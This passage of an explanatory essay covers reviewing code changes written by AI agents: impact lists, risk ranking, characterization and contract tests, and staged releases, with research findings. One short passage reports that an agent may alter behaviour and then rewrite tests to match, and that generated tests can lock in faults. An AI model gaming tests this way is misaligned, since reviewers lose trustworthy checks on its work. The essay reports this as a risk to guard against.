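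The first team still had to check the proof as a whole, because during the run the platform had checked each part separately, assuming that the statements that part relied on were true. When the last piece was in place, one of the agents told the team to describe the theorem as proved on the platform, "pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every theorem and then built the entire proof as a single project. Two outside checking tools also accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to prove the theorem in Lean, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the proof himself and it checks out.

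Lean also limited the harm from the agents' review mistakes. Before working on a statement, agents usually had others check that it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. If both had missed the error, agents would have wasted time on an impossible proof, but Lean would not have accepted the lemma. The shop had no similar check when its reviewer missed the revenue report.

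Proof checkers can have integration gaps too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the whole text. That contradiction could be used to prove any statement in Lean. The trick works only if a proof also trusts the compiler, which Lean lists as an extra assumption. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the trick doesn't affect it.

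Most old business software has no equivalent to Lean's check of a whole proof. Compilers and automated tests cover some connections, and in many languages the compiler would catch the renamed shipping function. It would not catch a report that counts a partly refunded order at full price, because that code is valid. Lean can check a complete proof of Fermat's theorem partly because the goal fits on one line and everyone agrees on it. The shop could write a similar rule that reported revenue must equal the money it kept, and test it after every change. Finance would first have to settle its accounting rule, and someone would have to remember that the report exists.

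## Structured review practices and the evidence for them

The shop has no proof checker to list what a change has broken, so its director has to look for the affected code by other methods. Some of these methods belong before coding, some during review and some just before release. Software teams used most of them long before coding agents existed, and the evidence for them rarely comes from people who direct several agents at once.

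### Limit the changes awaiting review

In the earlier example, a director with four busy agents fell at least 92 minutes further behind every hour. The director can stop this by capping the number of changes waiting for review, say at three. When three are waiting, no agent gets a new task until the director accepts or rejects one. Idle agents can repair rejected changes or gather test results for the waiting ones.

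The effect on waiting time follows from Little's law, which says that the average wait equals the number of waiting items divided by the number finished per day. If a director finishes six reviews a day and 12 changes are waiting, each change waits two days on average. With three waiting, the average is half a day, so the shared code has less time to change before the review. The director also has fewer pairs of changes to consider, 3 instead of 66. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents manage queues of pull requests. It addresses the problem that reviewers normally judge each change against the current shared code, but merging one change can make another unsafe.

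*An empirical study of WIP in kanban teams* covers more than 8,000 work items that five teams at one software company handled over four years. Items were completed faster when less work was in progress, though Little's law makes such a correlation likely. The study analysed speed and productivity, not missed defects.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that some groups at the company had thousands of reviews pending. Meta limits how many changes each automated source can merge per day without human review, with a maximum of 2,000 for sources with good safety records. This limit keeps automated changes from overwhelming the merge queue, but it doesn't indicate how many changes a person can read.

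It is less clear that capping the size of each change helps. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends flagging agents' pull requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly rejecting those without a plan and setting a 14-day time limit. These rules save reviewers' time, but the short refund module would pass them all. Bejar (2026), in *We Have a Code Review Problem*, warns that strict size limits can make coordination and integration harder. If the shop had split its change in two, one reviewer would have seen a new status that nothing used yet, and another would have seen a module using a status that already existed.

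### Write an impact list before coding

An impact list records what a change produces, who reads it and what each reader assumes. It addresses the main weakness of the diff, which leaves out code that nobody edited. The director, or an agent working for the director, can build it in four steps:

1. List everything the change will create or alter, including data values, files, messages and settings as well as functions.
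2. Search for the programs and people that use each item.
3. Write down what each of them assumes, in a form that someone could prove wrong, such as "every address has a postcode".
4. For each reader, either plan a change or record why it needs none.

The last step matters because it ensures that every reader ends with a decision. *StateHarness* (2026), a system that helps coding agents keep track of long projects, gives its agent the same instruction.

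No single search finds every reader.

| Where to search | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the changed code | Code that uses a changed function | Programs that share only data, and calls whose names a program assembles as it runs |
| Names of tables, columns and values | Programs in the repository that read the same data | Programs stored elsewhere, and queries that fetch every column without naming any |
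| The database's query log | Programs that read the data while the log was on, wherever their code is | Programs that didn't run in that period, and readers of exported copies |
| Configuration | Features that depend on a changed setting | Settings and software versions that differ between servers, as at Knight Capital |
| Scheduled jobs | Programs that run nightly or monthly | Jobs on someone's own computer or at another company |

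Call searches are the easiest to automate, but an empty result can be misleading. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) describes katIA, a tool that traces dependencies in the code and then has a language model refine the result. The tracing step does not cover indirect dependencies, behaviour that appears only at run time, or external libraries. It also returns an empty list for anything new that a change adds, as it would for the shop's refund module.

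The trigger for a search can also be too narrow. *StateHarness* searches for affected code when an agent deletes a source file, replaces one in a way that changes or removes definitions, or changes a function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs). Edits inside a function normally don't start a search, even though such an edit can store a new kind of value in a shared table.

A more ambitious proposal, *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026), would put dashboards, metrics and database structures in the same graph as the code. It would use both the links between items and similarities in their wording, so it could find a dashboard affected by a change even if the two share no words. So far, it has a proof of concept with five changes to a payment system.

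Agents can do much of the searching, but they miss things. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested them on upgrades to a program's external libraries. In some failures, the agent may have found the relevant library change but missed some of the helper functions or calls it affected. In 52.7% of tasks whose tests involved changed behaviour, none of four GPT-5.5 set-ups succeeded, compared with 17.0% of tasks in which only the test set-up changed. In *DAComp* (2025), the older GPT-5 had a 39% rate of missing necessary dependencies when it modified existing data pipelines. These dependencies were sources that a step relied on, which should be easier to find than unknown programs that rely on the step.

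People miss dependencies too, even in changes that look trivial. *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) examined changes to OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. In every category of change, developers had declared some dependencies only in the second or a later version of the change. One simple web-page edit relied on another change that created the folder it needed. A director therefore can't safely skip the search for dependencies because a change looks simple.

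The list can miss consumers nobody knows about. The query log is the best way to find them because it records what programs do, whether or not anyone remembers them. It has to run long enough to include month-end jobs and, for some businesses, year-end ones. The list should also state where someone searched and for what period, as in "no other readers in 30 days of queries", so that a colleague can check or correct the claim instead of putting too much trust in a bare "no other readers".

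Tracing effects by hand also takes effort. According to Kamalı and colleagues, it requires a mental model of the whole flow of execution, which overwhelms reviewers. They propose a separate impact-analysis agent whose report would appear beside the pull request, but the design is untested. Reviewers may be willing to demand such a report. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents described asking for things like a human explanation, disclosure of AI use or a named owner before they review AI-written pull requests.

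### Rank the parts of the change by risk

The director reviews the parts of the change in order of risk, judged by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo. This way, the director reads the riskiest parts while still fresh, regardless of the order of the files.

Osmani suggests giving a configuration change an automated style check and a glance, and giving payment code a full set of tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns the system. Matching review to risk is sensible, but the type of file is a poor guide to risk. Cloudflare's outage began with a change to database permissions that looked routine. It is better to rank changes by how many readers are on the impact list and how much those readers matter.

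Risk scores can help reviewers decide which changes need the most attention. Adams and colleagues describe a model at Meta that can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause production incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes would include six of them, and the other four would receive less attention. Changes that passed Meta's automated review had one-fiftieth of the usual incident rate, but the company had selected them for low risk, so this doesn't mean that automated review is fifty times safer.

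Finding the risky lines within a change is harder. Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight, a tool that picks out the few regions of a diff that most need a person's attention. On changes with a known problem, one of its top five findings was in the right place 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the company's existing AI reviewer. Spotlight reads only the diff and the files that the change modifies, so it can't point to a program that the change doesn't modify.

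Poor highlighting can also annoy reviewers. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), 48 of 55 early comments on a highlighting tool were negative. Users complained that it marked test files, machine-generated code and routine patterns. The highlighting was also ambiguous, because it could mark lines that had led the model to rate a change as safe. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

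### A review design based on trust

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to design a way of reviewing AI-written changes that span several files. In the first workshop, 17 participants listed the difficulties they faced, grouped them and voted on how serious each group was. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". The participants' problem was that an agent presents every part of its work with the same confidence, so a reviewer can't tell which parts need more care and has to read everything closely.

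Seven participants returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers turned into a prototype with three levels. The overview explains the whole change through diagrams and a guided tour of the agent's reasoning. The file level shows a risk rating for each file and warnings from an AI judge. At the lowest level, the reviewer reads the change in "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests.

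The researchers then showed an animated demonstration to developers and surveyed them. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as apparently AI-generated. The remaining 43 respondents, about a third of whom had attended one of the workshops, gave the levels average ratings between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort. The study is good evidence of what experienced developers want, but nobody reviewed code with the prototype, so it did not measure whether they would find more defects.

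The most promising part for finding integration gaps is the overview's diagram of how data moves through the system. It could include an old program at the end of the flow, which a list of changed files would leave out. Respondents rated the overview lowest of the three levels and the chunks highest. Chunks make a change easier to read but don't include code outside it.

The file level also has a simple rule that treats rarely changed files and lines as riskier. The researchers did not test it, but it would help in the shop example if the list of order statuses had not changed for years. The rule would then mark the new status as riskier, though the reviewer would still not see the revenue report.

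### Follow one real record to its last consumer

The director picks a real record that uses the new behaviour, removes any personal details and runs it through a test copy of the whole system. Before looking at each result, the director writes down what it should be. The director traces the record through every reader on the impact list, ending with the last program or person to receive the data.

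Tracing output through the whole system addresses a weakness of component tests, which usually stop where the component hands over its output. The best support comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which people were much better at recognising evidence of a silent defect than at obtaining it. The tasks were short programs, though, so a trace through a large system may be harder to interpret.

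One record tests only one path, and the test copy has to include the old programs, which can take days to set up the first time. A director who can't arrange that can run just the last consumer on a hand-made record, which takes minutes and tests the most important assumption.

### Give one reviewer a separate integration brief

Reviewers who all start from the same plan can repeat its omissions, so the director gives one reviewer, usually a model, a different starting point. This reviewer first reads the repository as it was before the change. For each shared table, file or message that the change will touch, the reviewer has to find the code that reads it and cite the lines containing that code's assumptions. It receives the diff only after doing this, then reports which assumptions no longer hold. The director withholds the existing impact list until the end so that the two searches are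 independent and comparing them shows what each missed.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers weak evidence that giving reviewers different roles helps them find more defects. A single review session found 57% of the defects in five of the project's own files and documents, while a panel of three reviewers with different roles found 84%. The panel also did more reviewing, so the gain may have come from the extra reviews rather than the different roles.

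Yang and colleagues' test and Stone's record suggest that telling AI reviewers to look beyond the diff helps only modestly, so the brief should require cited lines. A director can open a cited file in seconds, and a missing citation shows that the reviewer did not search.

### Checklists and guided review

A checklist could remind reviewers to do all of this, but experiments have found only small and uneven benefits. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues randomly assigned developers to review code with no guidance, an ordinary checklist or a guided checklist. The guided checklist showed only the questions relevant to each piece of code and led the reviewer through them step by step. Each participant reviewed one small and two large changes with planted defects, and 67 people provided usable data.

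| | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, large change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Average time for all reviews | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Median time for all reviews | 42 minutes | 46 minutes | 53 minutes |

Participants using the guided checklist did best on the small change, but their advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and mental effort. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with large change B, the most demanding of the three, and participants who used it found that review less taxing. Participants found so few defects that these differences are unreliable. About 72% of them did not regularly review code, so experienced reviewers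 might respond differently to the checklists.

The guided group also took about half an hour longer on average than the group without guidance, but the medians differed by only 10 minutes, which suggests that a few slow reviewers raised the average. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues think the strict sequence may have become a burden in long reviews, where people need freedom to move around the code.

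Making review feel easier doesn't always improve it. On the small change, participants who reported a higher mental load found more defects. The researchers suggest that reviewers with little experience have to make an effort to find any defects.

Other work suggests that review instructions should be short and specific. In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment on security reviews, asking reviewers to focus on security helped them find vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further gain. In preliminary user tests for *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024), reviewers followed a step-by-step guide to the end without skipping any changes, though this doesn't show that they found more defects. They had little motivation to follow written advice.

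A common objection to checklists is that people tick the boxes without thinking. Questions that someone can answer with "yes", such as "Have you considered downstream effects?", encourage this. "Which programs read this column, and what search did you run?" is better because a false answer is easy to expose. Two or three questions of this kind are probably more useful than a page of boxes, though no experiment described here has compared them.

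### Record what the old code does now

Before release, the director can protect old code with characterization tests. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) explains that these record what a system does, not what it should do. A developer runs the old program on a range of inputs, saves the outputs and turns each input and its output into a test. If a change alters any of those outputs, a test fails. The method suits poorly documented legacy code because nobody has to know the code's rules in advance.

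The same property means that the tests can preserve old bugs. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured a closely related danger with new code. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from three scientific and data-processing projects, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty versions without seeing the correct code, and the researchers ran each test on both versions.

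Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault: they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. In one case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the generated test required that error. Normal test generators would do worse than these figures suggest, because they discard tests that fail on the current code, including those that reveal the fault.

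These rates apply to code that already contains a fault, so they don't mean that 8–17% of all generated tests are harmful. Between 83% and 91% of the harmful tests still enforced their fault at the end of the period studied. Anyone who fixed the fault would see a failing test and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

The remedy is to label characterization tests as unapproved observations. When one fails, the director asks which behaviour is right before changing anything. Someone who knows the business should also check a sample of the recorded outputs, since a wrong total is often easier to spot than the faulty code that produced it.

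Agents should not be free to rewrite these tests during the change. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), language models regenerated tests after a program had changed. When the change altered functionality, they added an average of 9.7 tests and discarded 8.8 valid old ones. When it left behaviour the same, the new tests always covered less of the code than the old ones. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than the code, because an agent may change a program's behaviour and then "fix" the test to match.

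### Test the agreement between programs

A contract test checks that one program provides what another needs, and it runs whenever either changes. For example, a delivery program might require every address to have a postcode. If a new order form made postcodes optional, the contract test would fail even though the form's own tests passed. A characterization test, by contrast, checks that a single program's existing behaviour hasn't changed.

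Contracts often cover the form of the data better than its meaning. If a contract requires only that a price be a positive number, it will still pass after someone switches from prices with tax to prices without it. A worked example, such as an item whose price with tax is 12 euros, would catch the switch. The greater limitation is that somebody has to write a contract for each program that uses the data, so forgotten programs have none.

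### Run old and new side by side, then release in stages

In parallel running, the old and new versions process the same inputs, and the team compares their outputs while continuing to rely on the old version. The team has to block the new version's effects on outside systems, or customers could, for example, receive the same refund twice. The comparison should last long enough to include infrequent events such as a month-end closing.

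Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions works best when the two are meant to behave identically, because any difference is then a warning. A new feature is supposed to change some results, so a match can be a sign of trouble, and someone has to work out beforehand which outputs should differ.

A staged release limits the harm from defects that are still undiscovered. The team turns the change on for a small share of users, watches for problems and gradually extends it, keeping a way to roll back. Adams and colleagues describe this as normal practice at Meta. The two outages described earlier show how it can go wrong. Cloudflare staged its permission change but not the file that the change affected, and Knight's rollback spread the failure. A team should therefore stage the effects of a change as well as its code, and rehearse the rollback with data that the new version has written.

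The case for contract tests, parallel running and staged release rests mainly on how they work and on failures like these. That supports using them for high-stakes changes, but it doesn't show how many integration gaps they prevent.

### The refund change, step by step

The cap on open work might give the director time to look for the shop's revenue report, but the impact list is the first step that would reveal it. Searching for the order status leads to the report, while searching for calls to the new refund module misses it because the report never calls that module. If the report's code is in another repository, the list of scheduled jobs or one night of the database's query log can still lead to it. All these checks can be done before an agent writes any code.

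The director then asks finance how to count a partial refund. Suppose finance wants it subtracted on the day the customer gets the money back. An agent changes the report to do that and to stop with an error on any status the code doesn't handle. The shop releases the new report before the refund module, since the report also works when there are no partial refunds.

Running the old and repaired reports side by side is a good test of this repair. Until partial refunds begin, the two totals should match. On a day when 200 customers get 30 euros back, the repaired report should be 6,000 euros lower. Any other difference needs an explanation.

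If the impact list had missed the report, some later steps could still have caught it:

- **Risk ranking** would miss the report because it isn't in the diff, although the new status might rank high enough to make someone search for its readers.
- **Following a record** would expose it if the trace reached finance, because the report would add 90 euros to revenue instead of 60. A trace that stopped at the payment provider would look perfect.
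- **The integration brief** would probably expose it if the code is in the repository, because the reviewer would have to cite each program that reads the status.
- **Characterization tests** based on past orders would miss it, since none of those orders has a partial refund. If an agent added such an order and saved the report's answer, the test would protect the wrong figure of 90 euros.
- **A contract test** would fail on the new status if the report's contract allowed only the existing ones, but only if somebody had written that contract.
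- **Running the old and new shop software side by side** would miss it. The unrepaired report would count the order at 90 euros in both, and the matching totals would look reassuring.
- **A staged release** would limit the damage without making it obvious. With the feature on for 5% of customers, the error would be about 300 euros a day in revenue of 300,000.

A daily comparison of the report with the payment provider's records would catch even that small error, because the two should agree to the cent under finance's rule. Nobody would need to know how the report calculates its totals. The same comparison could protect a spreadsheet on an accountant's computer, which none of the code searches would find.

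Rolling back by switching off partial refunds would prevent new ones, but orders that already have the new status would remain in the table, and finance would have to correct the figures it had received.

### Keeping the extra work in proportion

Every review step adds to the load it is supposed to relieve. If the impact list and the trace take 20 minutes of the director's time per change, the fan-out formula gives 2.4 agents instead of 2.8, assuming two-hour runs and k at 0.5. If only one change in five needs these steps, they take an average of 4 minutes per change and the fan-out is 2.7. The steps save as much time as they take if they prevent one 40-hour repair in every 120 changes that receive them.

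The director therefore needs a quick way to decide which changes qualify. Checking whether a change alters data, messages or settings that other programs read is a better test than measuring its length. Agents can run the searches and draft the list while the director does other work, but the director still has to check the result. If there is time for only two steps, the director should keep the data search and the trace of one record, because they start from different places and neither requires the original plan to be complete.

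| Practice | Gap addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on changes awaiting review | Overload, and interactions between waiting changes | Weak to moderate for shorter waits; untested for missed defects |
| Impact list | Consumers that the plan and diff leave out | Good evidence of the problem; little on whether lists solve it |
| Ranking by risk | Attention spent on the wrong parts | Moderate for choosing among changes; weak for finding the faulty lines |
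| Three-level, trust-based review | No signal of which parts need more care | Weak: workshops and a survey about a demonstration |
| Following one real record | Errors beyond the component's own tests | Indirect: an experiment on recognising defects in short programs |
| Separate integration brief | Omissions that reviewers share | Weak: one small comparison, and mixed results from similar instructions |
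| Checklists and guided review | Forgotten checks | Mixed: controlled experiments with small or inconsistent benefits |
| Characterization tests | Unnoticed changes to old behaviour | Clear logic; strong evidence that generated tests can also protect faults |
| Contract tests | Broken assumptions between known programs | Clear logic; no measured effect on integration gaps |
| Running old and new side by side | Unintended differences in output | Clear logic; no measured effect on integration gaps |
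| Staged release with rollback | Damage from gaps that earlier steps missed | Common practice; case reports show how it can fail |
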